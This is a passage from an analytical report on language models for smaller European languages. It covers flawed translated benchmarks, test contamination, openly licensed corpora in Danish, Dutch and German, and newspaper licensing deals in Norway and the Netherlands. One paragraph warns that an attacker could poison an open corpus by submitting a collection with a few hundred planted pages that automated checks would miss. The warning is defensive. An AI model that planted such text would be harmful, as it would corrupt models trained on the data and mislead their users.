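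Each language had only one run. Native speakers checked the translated game files in six languages, none of which are in the table. An OpenAI model translated the files and an Anthropic model corrected them, and models from these two companies scored highest. Neither translator played the games, but a newer model may follow instructions more easily when an older model from the same company phrased them. This can't explain most of the gap, because the closed models also led by at least 16 points in English, which needed no translation.

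Results from India are similar. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), which tests whether models follow instructions in 14 languages, closed models scored more than ten points higher than open-weight ones. The open-weight models did nearly as well in Hindi as in English, but scored about 18 points lower in Odia and Sanskrit. The best open-weight model had only 27 billion weights, so size may again explain part of the gap with closed models.

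In the word games, the open-weight models did better in languages with more public web text, with a correlation of 0.72. For the closed models there was practically no correlation. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that public web crawls alone can't make a model equally good in every language. That seems right, but nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows what data their models learned Maltese from.

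### Translated tests and tests written in the language

Translating an English test is quick and gives every language the same questions. *Towards Cross-Lingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) introduced EU20, a set of five English tests translated into 20 languages with DeepL, and used it to compare 40 models.

Thellmann and colleagues later checked the translated tests for faults. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description. Of the 10,042 questions in its main set, 327 had an empty answer option in at least one language. The team also had three language models mark translation errors and accepted an error if two agreed. They found no error in 73% of the items in ARC, the science test, 66% in the general-knowledge test MMLU, and only 19% in HellaSwag. Most of the mistranslations impaired the meaning. Danish, Dutch and Swedish had fewer errors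 than the Baltic and Balkan languages, but error rates varied much more between tests than between languages.

Human readers have been harsher. Ingimundarson and colleagues had three specialists in Icelandic read samples from 12 tests in that language, which EU20 does not cover. None of them marked any HellaSwag item as valid. Fewer than 10% of the MMLU items were valid, though the sample had only 28. In one machine translation of ARC, 20% of the items were valid and 37% were severely flawed. In another, from the Icelandic company Miðeind, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed. The sample from WinoGrande, a common-sense test that people had translated and adapted, had no severely flawed items.

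Some of the errors would mislead any model. In Miðeind's version, Icelandic surnames replace foreign ones, so a question about the inventor of pasteurisation refers to "Louis Guðmundsson". Other questions are in correct Icelandic but are odd tests of the language, such as one about why Nevada gets so little rain. An automatic check for translation errors would pass that question.

Tests built on human work can also contain errors. In a reading test that its publishers describe as free of machine translation, the answer marked correct for one question is the Icelandic word for the bird turkey, when it should be the country. EuroEval's grammar test uses real Icelandic text, mostly speeches in parliament. Some sentences labelled correct are interrupted mid-clause by a note that the Speaker rang the bell, and some labelled corrupted are still good Icelandic after the software has deleted a word.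 The test's developers had checked a sample of the corruptions, but only in Danish.

EuroEval leaves its Icelandic versions of HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC out of the published ranking, although its software can still run them. Ingimundarson and colleagues could not find EuroEval's criteria for excluding them. They acknowledge that they knew which tests were machine-translated when judging their quality, and that they didn't measure whether the flaws change the order of the models. A test with many bad questions can still rank models correctly if those questions lower all the models' scores equally.

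Translation is getting better. *Recovered in Translation* describes an automatic method that compares several candidate translations over multiple rounds, and reports clearly higher quality in eight languages, including Estonian, Lithuanian and Slovak. Cohere's *Global MMLU* offers a human-verified test in 42 languages, but according to Thellmann and colleagues, people edited only subsets of it, in selected languages. Better translation would remove the empty options and the invented surnames, but the test would still follow an American school syllabus rather than an Icelandic one, and it wouldn't show whether a model knows Norwegian comma rules.

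### Safety tests

Much less is known about whether models behave safely in smaller languages. The joint government exercise described earlier covered no official EU language besides English and French. NorEval tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and Nielsen and colleagues mention a Danish benchmark that measures toxicity and fairness. Neither benchmark shows whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English would also refuse it in Danish.

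A garbled translation of an English safety test can make a model look safe, because a model that doesn't understand a request for help with a crime won't help with it. One test of gender bias fits Icelandic badly because it needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the grammatical gender of an occupation, and most Icelandic occupation words are masculine whoever does the job. The language model that wrote the sentences invented feminine forms that don't exist, and Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt that the Icelandic results mean much.

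Some open models have no safety alignment to test yet. OpenEuroLLM warns users that Prelude is not "safety-aligned yet", so anyone who builds a Finnish or Maltese chatbot on it has to do the safety work themselves, including finding or writing the tests.

### Whether to publish the questions

The Icelandic specialists found these faults because the questions were public. If the test had been hidden, Icelandic speakers would have seen only the scores. But publishing the questions also makes contamination more likely.

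Hiding the test questions protects them only partly, since testing a closed model normally means sending every question to the company that runs it. It also requires people to trust whoever holds the questions. If a test leaks, a smaller language may have few people who can write a new one. Rankings based on users' votes avoid fixed questions, but Nielsen and colleagues fear that these rankings need more volunteers than a small language can supply.

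A compromise is to publish the rules and generate new questions for each round. The word games work like this, and a model that has memorised an old solution still has to play by the rules for several turns. Hakimov and colleagues don't claim that their test is immune to memorisation, because the word lists come from public sources such as Wikipedia. Another option is to publish part of a test, so that speakers can judge its quality, and leave the rest with an independent body. That only works if the two parts are equally good, so the body would have to let a few speakers check this.

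### Searching the corpus for the test

Outsiders can search an open corpus for leaked test questions. They usually cut each question into short runs of words, search for those, and have someone read the matches, since a common phrase or a quotation can match by accident. They can then score the model again on the questions not found in the corpus. If the score drops sharply, memorization probably explains part of the original score, though the remaining questions may just be harder. A simple search will miss translated copies like those the Apertus team found.

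Nielsen and colleagues traced one possible leak of test data into training data. Text-generating models did much better on an English test of film-review sentiment than on similar tests in other languages. The English test is part of FLAN, a collection included in OLMo's public corpus, Dolma, and OLMo did very well on it. They treat a leak as possible, not proven, because the English test may also be easier. They couldn't have found this overlap if the corpus had been undisclosed, and the audits described earlier found that developers hardly ever report such overlaps in full.

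Enevoldsen and colleagues mark the sources in Danish Dynaword that benchmarks also use, so that developers can leave them out of training. One is the Danish Dependency Treebank, whose sentences EuroEval corrupts to make its Danish grammar test. Dynaword includes the sentences without their grammatical annotation, but a model trained on the correct versions might still spot the corrupted ones more easily. Another is Nordjylland News, a set of regional news articles used to test summarising. But the marks cover only Danish Dynaword. If a developer starts from Gemma, as this team did, the same sentences may already have been in Google's undisclosed training text.

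In *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) tested 111 models on 4,633 expressions and 171 single words from Quebec French, each with ten possible definitions. One expression, literally "fasten your toque with wire", means to brace yourself. On average, closed models chose the right definition for 83% of the expressions and 91% of the words, while open models did so for 35% and 40%. The open models' averages exclude the 40 weakest models, which did worse than guessing on at least one of the two tests. About two thirds of the models did significantly better on expressions from France than on those from Quebec, and models specially tuned for French did no better on the Quebec expressions.

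Size may explain part of the gap, because the team's hardware limited it to open models of up to about 32 billion weights, but size was a poor guide to performance within that range. OpenAI models also wrote the test's wrong definitions, which other OpenAI models might have recognised more easily as a result. Beauchemin and colleagues think the main reason is training text. The closed models may have been trained on far more text from Quebec, such as novels and news, and learned the idioms from it as a person would. Or they may have been trained on the web pages from which the team took some of its questions and answers. A Quebec ministry could expect the models to cope with expressions outside the test only if the first explanation is right. The team concluded that it was impossible to know which is right, because the companies have not published their training data.

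## How openly licensed corpora are built: Danish, Dutch and German

A team that wants to publish an openly licensed corpus has to find text with suitable terms and check each source. Teams working on Danish, Dutch and German have described how they do this, and they disagree about which text qualifies.

### Why a Danish team started again

Danish already had an open corpus, the Danish Gigaword, which Derczynski and colleagues built so that people could work on Danish without paying licence fees. But it was a single release with no clear way for others to add to or correct it. Enevoldsen and colleagues wanted a corpus that would keep growing and that nobody would have to withdraw.

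A leading Danish language model that Enevoldsen had helped build was taken down after threats of legal action over copyright. The Nordic Pile, a 1.2-terabyte collection of text in the Nordic languages, was never released, presumably also because of copyright. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in the Netherlands, where the open model GEITje was taken down after complaints about the Dutch text it was trained on.

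Neither team mentions a court ruling in these cases, so the threat of a dispute apparently stopped the developers from distributing the two models, which newcomers needed to repeat earlier experiments.

### Danish Dynaword's rules and routine

Danish Dynaword has four rules. Every source must have an open licence that others can trace, outsiders must be able to rebuild a substantially similar dataset, the documentation must meet the field's usual standards, and there must be a documented way to extend the corpus.

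Enevoldsen and colleagues use *Alice in Wonderland* to explain what makes a licence traceable. Readers have to trust a compiler who writes only that the book is in the public domain, but if the entry says that the author died in 1898, they can check the date against the copyright term, which in the EU is normally 70 years after the author's death.

The maintainers find most sources through earlier Danish projects, the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face and a government catalogue of Danish language resources. Others come from personal contacts and suggestions posted on the project's page. They first reject anything that isn't Danish, isn't openly licensed, or was shared by someone who had no right to license it. They can ask university staff for legal advice on hard cases. Then they collect the text, check that it is readable, and remove duplicates and very short documents. They do little other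 cleaning, so that users can choose their own filters.

Each source in Danish Dynaword has a datasheet describing the text and its licence and, where possible, a script that collects the text again. According to the corpus's *Changelog* (2025), a new script for Danish laws and regulations made the collection repeatable and added more documents. Automated tests check the format and documentation and look for duplicate or empty texts. Danish Foundation Models, the partnership of universities and a research institute behind the corpus, explains that contributors who change a dataset must run these tests, update the statistics and raise the version number. Researchers can request a particular version to train on exactly the same text as someone else.

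One contribution from September 2025, *wiki-comments* (2025), added 11,592 discussion pages from the Danish Wikipedia, or about 6.1 million tokens. The contributor changed 17 files, including the data, the datasheet, the changelog, the test log and a collection script. The script downloads a dated copy of Wikipedia, selects the discussions and drops lines that a language identifier does not classify as Danish. But a leftover command stops it just before it removes duplicates and saves the result, so anyone who ran it unchanged would get a count of documents and no corpus. Deleting one line fixes the problem, which the automated tests evidently missed. A published script is good evidence of how a team collected its text, but someone has to run it to find out whether it works.

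### How large the Danish corpus is

The table compares Danish Dynaword with other Danish collections. The figures come from Enevoldsen and colleagues, except the size of the later version of Dynaword, which comes from the dataset's page, Danish Foundation Models' *Danish Dynaword*.

| Danish text | Tokens | Openly licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus, Danish part | about 0.3 billion | Yes |
| Danish Gigaword, public parts | about 1 billion | Yes |
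| Danish Dynaword, version 1.2.7 (2025) | 4.8 billion | Yes |
| Danish Dynaword, version 1.2.14 | 6.78 billion | Yes |
| Corpus for the Danish model SnakModel | about 13.6 billion | No |
| FineWeb, Danish part | about 26 billion | No |

Dynaword began with the public parts of Gigaword, minus about 160 million tokens of tweets, web-crawl text, some copyrighted film subtitles, and newspaper text that scrambling had made incoherent. The team then added many new sources, bringing the corpus to about a quarter the size of the Danish part of FineWeb. The corpus has been updated from version 1.2.14 to at least 1.2.20, so it may be larger today.

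Nearly all of the roughly two billion tokens added between the two versions in the table came from only two kinds of text: newspapers printed between 1660 and 1849, and administrative publications. Enevoldsen and colleagues say in the May 2026 version of their paper that companies, public bodies and researchers have all contributed.

### Common Corpus and the problem of scans

Common Corpus, built by Langlais and colleagues, is much larger. It has about two trillion tokens, with at least 10 billion in each of nine languages. The team took old books and newspapers in bulk from libraries and the Internet Archive, and used an index of scientific papers to find those with open licences. Much of the rest comes from government documents, computer code, Wikipedia and video transcripts. Where no established library had confirmed a work's copyright status, the team checked it against rules based on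 the author's lifetime and the work's age. Very little of this text is in ordinary web corpora. The team found that fewer than 2% of the pages from the 1,000 leading websites in FineWeb overlapped with Common Corpus.

Much of the old text in Common Corpus comes from scans, and the quality varies greatly. Enevoldsen and colleagues considered the Danish part for Dynaword but rejected it because most of it was unreadable. It generally scored below 0.7 on a measure of how much of a text consists of letters. They also criticised Common Corpus for having no public code for repeating the collection and for describing its licences vaguely. Langlais and colleagues say that they provide the source address and licence for the vast majority of documents, and they have released their cleaning tools.

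One of those tools is a language model that corrects scanning errors. It reportedly changes few correct words, but on badly damaged pages it may rewrite the text instead of restoring it. A reader who finds an odd sentence in a corrected document would therefore need the original scan to tell whether the author or the model wrote it.

In German Commons, Gienapp and colleagues started from the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus and kept 70 billion after applying stricter rules on licences and quality. Users of smaller languages should therefore treat a token count in a large multilingual collection as an upper limit on the usable text, even when every licence is in order.

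### A Dutch corpus without Wikipedia

The Dutch project GPT-NL, funded by the Ministry of Economic Affairs, needed text for a model that companies could use commercially. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe the part of this text that the project has published in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*. It has 36.4 billion Dutch tokens, which they say are in no other training corpus for language models. It also has 207 billion tokens of English, 48 billion mainly of German and Danish, and 232 billion of computer code, so Dutch makes up only about 7% of the total.

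The team obtained most of the new Dutch text by working with the institutions that hold it. Municipal council documents supply 14.1 billion tokens, and courts, parliament, ministries and archives supplied much of the rest. The team converted the Utrecht archive's scans into text itself. It read samples from each source before setting the filters, because a standard filter may score a Dutch dialect as poor Dutch and remove it.

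The 36.4 billion figure probably overstates the amount of distinct text. The team did not remove duplicates across sources, and three of the government collections, which together make up more than half the Dutch text, may contain the same documents.

The corpus contains no Wikipedia text, because the team excluded everything with a share-alike condition. As a partial replacement it used Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone may reuse without conditions. An entry in Wikidata links a subject to a property and a value, such as Willem-Alexander, noble title, Prince of Orange. The team turned these entries into text in three steps:

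1. A script put each fact into a simple Dutch sentence, in this case stating that Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange.
2. Microsoft's language model Phi-4 rewrote the sentences, because the script's output was repetitive and sometimes unnatural.
3. The team removed trivial facts and entries about people who have no Wikipedia page.

This produced 1.3 billion tokens of text, which van Oort and colleagues admit is still less well written than human text. Another 6.2 billion tokens come from English and Spanish video transcripts that were machine-translated into Dutch. In total, language or translation models produced about a fifth of the new Dutch text.

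Enevoldsen and colleagues kept machine-translated and model-written text out of Dynaword. Van Oort and colleagues accept it if the facts come from a lawful source and the model is unlikely to reproduce much of its own training text. Their use of Phi-4 still raises the doubt that led the Common Pile team to exclude model-written text, because Microsoft has not published what Phi-4 was trained on.

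### Whether share-alike reaches the weights

van Oort and colleagues exclude share-alike text because the law has not settled whether a language model is an adaptation of what it learned from. They point out that training transforms the text into weights and that models sometimes memorise passages. If a model is an adaptation, a company that trained on Wikipedia might have to release its model under Wikipedia's licence, which many companies would not accept.

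The opposing view is that share-alike does not apply to the weights. Each document changes billions of numbers very slightly, and normally nobody can recover a particular article from them, so a developer who distributes the weights is not distributing an adapted article. Under the current Creative Commons licences, the conditions also do not apply where a copyright exception already permits the use, and the EU's exceptions for text and data mining may cover the copying that training requires. The main difficulty for this view is memorisation, because a model that reproduces an article arguably contains a copy of it.

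Gienapp and colleagues do not argue for this view, but they accept share-alike text and advise developers to check whether the licences suit their purpose. Dynaword and Common Corpus also include it. KL3M, an English corpus of mostly government records, excludes it, as did the Apertus team when choosing data for version 1.5.

The Dutch rule against share-alike text would exclude a much larger share of the available text in some languages than in others. Share-alike text makes up about 5% of German Commons but more than a third of Danish Dynaword, going by the licences on the dataset's page. The rule also excludes Wikipedia, often one of the few broad and reasonably current sources in a smaller language. Developers who already plan to release their model openly have less reason to follow the rule. For a company that wants to keep its model private, following it is understandable until a court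 decides the issue.

### Finding licences on web pages

Most web pages carry no open licence, but software can search for those that do. Van Oort and colleagues helped develop a tool for this, whose output is called C5. The tool searches the structure of each page for Creative Commons links and licence information. It records whether they appear in the header, the footer or the main text, and whether several licences conflict. Earlier tools mostly searched for the licence's web address anywhere on the page, so they could not distinguish an article about Creative Commons from an article under a Creative Commons licence.

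The new tool can still misidentify what a license notice covers, for instance when the license in a footer applies only to the site's icons. Langlais and colleagues left such web text out of Common Corpus for now because earlier projects had all struggled with this problem.

For GPT-NL, the team wanted no false positives, so it grouped the pages by website and kept only sites with suitable licences in the header or footer. People then checked the sites with the most text by hand, and the team kept only those that passed. The tool had found 2.76 billion Dutch tokens, and 37 million words remained after these checks.

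That drop does not measure the software's error rate, because the first figure includes duplicates from seven crawls and pages with share-alike or non-commercial terms, which the project would have rejected even if the software had made no mistakes. It does suggest that web pages will add little to an openly licensed corpus under strict rules. Checking by hand also favours large sites, so a local history society with a few hundred good pages may never be checked.

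### Laws, minutes and old newspapers

Gienapp and colleagues built German Commons from 41 sources, taking text mainly from libraries, universities and public bodies, and attached a licence to every document. They relied on the providers' licence information without checking it independently, citing the scarcity of open German text and the standing of the institutions. The Common Pile team, by contrast, audited its sources.

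All three national corpora are lopsided in the way described earlier. The shares in the table are calculated from the token counts the three teams published.

| Corpus | Tokens in the main language | Largest kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Danish Dynaword, version 1.2.14 | 6.78 billion | Law and administration, 47%; news, 16% |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 36.4 billion | Government, parliament and law, 68%; machine-translated or model-written text, 21% |
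| German Commons | 154.56 billion | News, 47%; books and other cultural texts, 35% |

The news is mostly old. In Dynaword, about 95% of it predates 1850. The German newspapers come from archives that begin in the seventeenth century, and the largest ends in 1994. A model trained on these newspapers may learn good newspaper prose but very little about the current government. Science makes up about half a percent of German Commons, and economics less than a tenth of a percent.

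Everyday language is harder still to find. Dynaword's social media text all comes from one forum, Heste-nettet ("the horse net"). The corpus's "conversation" category consists almost entirely of film subtitles and parliamentary speech. Recordings of ordinary conversation supply only 1.6 million tokens, or about 0.02% of the corpus. The Dutch team's main source of informal speech is the translated videos, so a model may learn to talk in Dutch about what English and Spanish speakers talk about.

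How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Van Oort and colleagues want a model that can interpret documents its users supply, rather than one that knows everything itself. Council minutes and court rulings are suitable training data for that purpose, but they prepare a model poorly for informal writing, such as an angry message from a teenager.

Old text also contains the prejudices of its time. Van Oort and colleagues found a lot of harmful content in the Dutch archives but kept these collections for their historical value, with risk ratings for users. Gienapp and colleagues ran an automatic classifier on about 385,000 paragraphs and found hardly anything toxic. German newspapers and books from the same periods are unlikely to be so much less prejudiced, so the classifier may be missing prejudice expressed in old-fashioned language.

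### Wrong labels, planted text and upkeep

A licence label can be wrong even in a careful project. Version 1.2.14 of Dynaword lists the Danish Wikipedia under a licence that waives all rights, although Wikipedia's text is share-alike. A developer who followed the Dutch rule and relied on these labels would have included 173 million tokens of share-alike text, which the rule is meant to exclude. The later test copy, *Dynaword Staging/Sandbox*, lists the share-alike licence, so the maintainers seem to have corrected the mistake.

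The same version lists 272 million tokens of film subtitles as free of all rights. This is questionable, because someone who translates a film's dialogue does not normally own the rights to the script. The teams also disagree about EU documents. Gienapp and colleagues list the EuroVoc collection under a share-alike licence, while van Oort and colleagues include EuroVoc text in a corpus that is supposed to exclude share-alike material.

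A model trained on open data can still produce copyrighted content. Some texts may be wrongly labelled, and a text under a Creative Commons attribution licence is still copyrighted, so a model that recites it without naming the author may breach the licence. Enevoldsen therefore overstates the case when he says in the Center for Humanities Computing's *Danish Dynaword*, an announcement from Aarhus University, that open data "completely removes" this risk. His paper is more cautious, acknowledging that seemingly open datasets may contain copyrighted material. As a remedy, the maintainers keep a changelog that shows which sources they have removed.

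Open contributions also create a security risk. Enevoldsen and colleagues found large changes to the data hard to review and even small corrections difficult to handle. They warn that this makes poisoning more likely. An attacker could submit a useful collection containing a few hundred planted pages, which tests for duplicates and correct formatting would not detect. The researchers report no such attack. If one happened, the version history would help show who added the text and when, but models already trained on it would still be affected.

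Upkeep depends on a small number of people. The Dynaword paper credits a single author with reviewing the licences. Someone also has to answer complaints, and the project promises to leave text that infringes copyright out of its next release. It doesn't say what happens to earlier versions. Researchers need those to repeat experiments, but a rights holder would presumably want the text removed from them too.

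Removing personal data also takes continuing work. Langlais and colleagues improved their software's detection of telephone numbers from under 60% to 85%. van Oort and colleagues checked 100 documents by hand and found no remaining personal data, but with a sample of that size, up to about 3% of documents could still contain some.

### What other languages can expect

Enevoldsen and colleagues call Danish an ideal case for their method because it has enough willing contributors but is still a manageable size. They have tried the method only on Danish. The documented cases are probably the more successful ones, since a team that found almost no open text in a much smaller language would have had little to publish. The papers also do not report how many working hours the collecting and licence checks took, which another language community would need to know before starting.

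Ministries, courts and parliaments also write in Danish, Dutch and German every day, whereas Lombard has no national parliament whose minutes a team could collect. Danish and German law leave many official texts free of copyright. Dynaword's legal and administrative text alone comes to 3.18 billion tokens, about as much as all the Basque text in HPLT 3.0.

Van Oort and colleagues wanted text for GPT-NL in Frisian, a language spoken in the north of the Netherlands. Their licence tool found 197 million tokens, but only about three million would remain if the project's checks reduced the Frisian text in the same proportion as the Dutch.

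## Paid access to copyrighted text: Norway and the Netherlands

Openly licensed corpora contain hardly any recent journalism, because publishers make their living by selling it. Two public projects have obtained modern newspapers by offering publishers money. The National Library of Norway pays a fixed yearly fee, while the developers of the Dutch language model GPT-NL have promised a share of future income. In both cases the developers may train on the articles but not publish them, so they have better text but cannot release the whole corpus openly.

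### How the Mímir results changed earlier permissions

Some of the library's agreements with Norwegian newspapers had permitted redistribution for "language technology" purposes, but Mímir's results led some rights holders to demand the new, narrower interpretation described earlier. De la Rosa and colleagues therefore withheld the exact base models and released two replacements under a permissive licence, one trained from scratch and one starting from Mistral 7B. Both were trained on "core", the base corpus without the disputed newspapers.

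Users lost little by this, but people outside the consortium cannot download the base models whose scores the paper reports or the extended models. They therefore cannot rerun the comparison that showed the newspapers' value, even though the library and the rights holders later cited that value as the basis for an annual payment.

The episode also shows that redistribution rights are less secure under a negotiated agreement than under a standard open licence. A Creative Commons licence is irrevocable, so a newspaper that had used one could not have withdrawn permission for copies already in circulation.

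### What Norway pays for

The full text of Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material*, dated 19 December 2025, is public. Kopinor, which licenses copying for Norwegian authors and publishers, signed it on behalf of 23 associations, including those of journalists, editors and newspaper companies. The library pays NOK 45 million for 2026, and the fee then rises with consumer prices. Under the normal notice terms, the agreement runs until at least the end of 2027, so the library has committed itself to about NOK 90 million. Mímir included about 9 billion words from the publishers' newspapers. If the new corpus is of similar size, the fee would be about NOK 5 per thousand words per year.

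The agreement covers only text from the press and leaves out books, magazines, the weekly and specialised press, and all pictures. This scope fits Mímir's finding that newspapers improved a model more than books did.

In Mímir, the publishers' text hardly helped the models that started from Mistral, so Mímir supports the fee less strongly if the library starts from another developer's model. The contract allows this and does not regulate what that developer trained the model on. The fee might still be a fair price for lawful access, but in that case higher test scores would be a poor reason to pay it.

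The library may give the trained models to the public free of charge, under a licence attached to the contract. The contract bans specialised models that can deliver media and news services. Participating publishers are exempt from one clause of the licence, presumably the one containing this ban. The library must look for breaches, warn offenders and, if they persist, end their right to use the model. A start-up could not use the model to build a rival to a newspaper, though a municipality could use it to build a benefits assistant. Because of the ban, the model would not meet the Open Source AI Definition.

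The library has no right to pass the corpus on. A company that wants it must first get permission from the rights holders, and the library will then help deliver the text. Norwegian universities may train research models on the material only where a law, regulation or agreement already allows the library to share it with them.

Publishers can withdraw their works from future training at any time. They can also list individual articles for removal because of defamation, data protection, copyright or any other reason they consider relevant. They update the list every three months, and the library must then delete everything on it. This could help someone whom a newspaper wrongly accused of a crime, if the newspaper lists the article. But a researcher trying to trace an older model's error might find that the library had deleted the source. Rights holders may see the library's record of deletions,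 but the public has no right to see it.

Kopinor does not represent everyone who has written for a Norwegian newspaper. Norway addresses this through extended collective licensing, under which an agreement with a sufficiently representative organisation can also cover people who never joined it. An existing Kopinor agreement of this kind lets people in Norway use the library's website to read digitised books published up to 2005. For language models, the extension would spare the library from tracing every freelance contributor, but it depends on approval from the Norwegian Industrial Property Office. Without approval, the library may use only the works of people Kopinor represents. If the extension turns out not to cover the training, the library and Kopinor must equally share the cost of claims from people Kopinor does not represent.

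The contract is not entirely clear about how old an article must be before the library can use it. Its English text covers press publications "up to one year from the date of publication", which seems to mean articles less than a year old, but Kopinor's website describes newspaper content more than one year old. The website is very probably right, because the contract elsewhere treats it as essential that the training text represent different time periods, which a single year of newspapers could not do. A one-year delay would also protect publishers' sales of current news, and the English wording is most likely a clumsy description of that delay. If the corpus were open, anyone could settle this by checking the articles' dates.

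### The Dutch publishers' deal

Three organisations are building GPT-NL: the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. They announced it as an "open" model in TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023). The government provided €13.5 million. Slides from GPT-NL (2026) describe a model with 26 billion weights, which the team pretrained on about 1.8 trillion tokens between June and December 2025.

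The public corpus described earlier supplied most of the text but very little modern journalism. In July 2025, members of the trade association NDP Nieuwsmedia agreed to supply articles from more than 30 national and regional news titles. The news agency ANP joined them. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), this added over 20 billion tokens and was expected to double the amount of high-quality Dutch in the training data.

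The publishers worried about what would happen to their articles inside a model. TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) says the team responded with extra measures to stop users extracting licensed text. The publishers get nothing in advance, but contributors will share half of the model's net licence revenue, according to Paul Keller's analysis for Open Future, *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026). Keller adds that it is unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will receive any of it.

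Norwegian rights holders receive their annual fee of NOK 45 million (roughly €4 million) whether or not anyone uses the library's models, while Dutch publishers' payments depend on GPT-NL's sales. To pay its contributors as much, GPT-NL would need about €8 million in net licence revenue every year, more than half of its starting budget.

The team first planned to let contributors join and leave whenever they liked, but it could not retrain the model for every departure or make sure that every customer switched to the latest version. A contributor who leaves can now either have the team try to keep their text out of the model's answers or continue to be paid until a new version replaces the current one. Contributors can also join a Content Board, which gives them a say in the project's future.

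These promises affect the weights as well as the corpus. TNO's project web page, *GPT-NL*, explains that a controlled licence lets the team know who uses the model and tell those users about changes, for example after a contributor opts out. The team could not do this if anyone could download the weights anonymously. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that the weights will be available on request, at prices that cover running costs, as the subsidy requires. TNO publishes the source code, but GPT-NL is not fully open even by the standard in TNO's own report on the openness of language models (TNO, 2026).

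Access was still limited in late 2026. In February, TNO expected a wider release in the second half of the year, for researchers as well as paying customers. The Dutch national library, KB, began studying possible uses in June. In November, TNO's project page listed a newsroom trial at the publisher DPG Media but no general release.

### The comparison with Apertus

In June 2026, Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the NFI's part of GPT-NL until September 2025, published a critical analysis of the model's test scores. The scores came from a technical document that TNO had released without publicity in late 2025. As Keller recounts, Rijgersberg compared GPT-NL with GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and the more recent Mistral Small 3.2 on four Dutch tests. At least two of the three beat GPT-NL on each test, although none had been built for Dutch. GPT-NL scored barely better than guessing on factual knowledge.

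Keller then added the smaller version of Apertus, with 8 billion weights, to find out whether copyright rules were to blame. Apertus respects opt-outs but otherwise uses the open web, whereas GPT-NL uses only text it has explicit permission to use. Apertus did better on all four tests, which covered factual knowledge, grammar, reading comprehension and summarising. It scored 41.46 for factual knowledge, on a scale where guessing scores about 0 and a perfect model 100. GPT-NL scored 61 for summarising, but the measure does not start from zero, and a small model that summarises Dutch badly gets about the same score.

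Keller calls the comparison uncontrolled and says GPT-NL's scores are provisional because the team had not yet tuned the model to follow instructions. He used the untuned version of Apertus, so comparing GPT-NL with Apertus is fairer than comparing it with GPT-3.5. He expects tuning to help GPT-NL somewhat but not dramatically.

He also points out that Apertus won despite being smaller, but its size was less of a handicap than it sounds because Apertus had much more training. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. That product is about 2.6 times as large for Apertus (8 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens) as for GPT-NL (26 billion weights, 1.8 trillion tokens). Some of the gap may therefore come from GPT-NL's small budget, which a different copyright policy would not have fixed.

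The policy did keep a lot of Dutch text out of GPT-NL's training data. Rijgersberg puts its Dutch training data at under 55 billion tokens, while the web collection HPLT 3.0 has more than 150 billion. The missing web pages would also have covered more subjects. But the Comma models described earlier, which learned only from openly licensed English, performed about as well as Llama models of their size, so strict licensing alone does not have to reduce a model's factual knowledge to the level of guessing, at least in English. Keller's conclusion that the policy is what holds GPT-NL back is plausible, but his comparison can't separate the policy's effect from that of the budget, the choice of text or mistakes in training.

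GPT-NL's developers want a model that interprets documents its users supply, so it does not need to store many facts. In July 2025, almost a year before the dispute, TNO listed its intended tasks as summarising, simplifying and extracting information from text. In TNO's *Time setter story* (2026), Jesse van Oort, who led the data collection, describes a model that connects documents while the data stays within the organisation as much as possible. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) reports that the project does not aim to compete with the largest international models.

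This is a good answer to the factual knowledge score, but not to the others. An assistant that looks up the municipality's current rules has less need to remember them, and may be safer if it doesn't try, but it still needs to be good at summarising and reading comprehension. According to the project's slides, the model can handle only 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, at a time. Unless the team has since raised this limit, the question, the retrieved documents and the answer must all fit within it, which is awkward for a model meant to read council reports.

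TNO's *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026) makes the reasonable point that a model with a low benchmark score may still suit a particular task. Showing this requires results from the task itself, which GPT-NL's pilots could provide. One tests the model in Gem, a chatbot used by almost 30 municipalities, which held nearly 70,000 conversations in 2024. Another compares it with the best model now used to help officials write clear letters. The Interior Ministry is paying for three of the first five pilots, and TNO and the NFI are running the other two themselves. Published results would therefore be much more convincing if outsiders could reproduce them.

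The two sides disagree on how well GPT-NL summarises. In TNO's progress report, product manager Saskia Lensink said that it did better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", while Keller places it at the bottom of the useful range. Both may be right, because they compared it with different models. Any Dutch speaker who had the weights could give the model a hundred council documents and judge the summaries.

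### A levy instead of individual licences

Keller doubts that publishers will earn much from GPT-NL, since half the revenue of an uncompetitive model is "50% of next to nothing". He proposes a levy on the revenue from all commercial uses of models trained on publicly available information. Developers could train on such text without permission, and rights holders could no longer opt out. In return, they would gain a right to payment that they could not sign away.

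GPT-NL's arrangement already works in a similar way, with a common fund, a formula for dividing it according to use, and payments that depend on the model's revenue. But a contract binds only the developers who sign it, and the companies with the most revenue have the least reason to sign, whereas a law could make them pay. Keller would also spread the money more widely, to public-interest media, libraries and archives, open content platforms and public AI infrastructure. Publishers could still sell licences that let models look up articles to answer questions, and for current news these may be worth more than licences for training.

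Keller reports that rights holders have so far opposed such levies, but he does not give their reasons. The two agreements suggest that publishers would lose much of their bargaining power. Norwegian publishers kept specialised news models off the market and obtained a right to have articles removed. Dutch publishers secured protection against extraction and a seat on the Content Board. They could demand these conditions because they could refuse to supply the text. Under a levy, more companies would pay them, but a newspaper could not keep its archive out of a model that competes with it. The amount they received would also depend on a rate set by politicians and a formula for dividing the money, both of which could be disputed.

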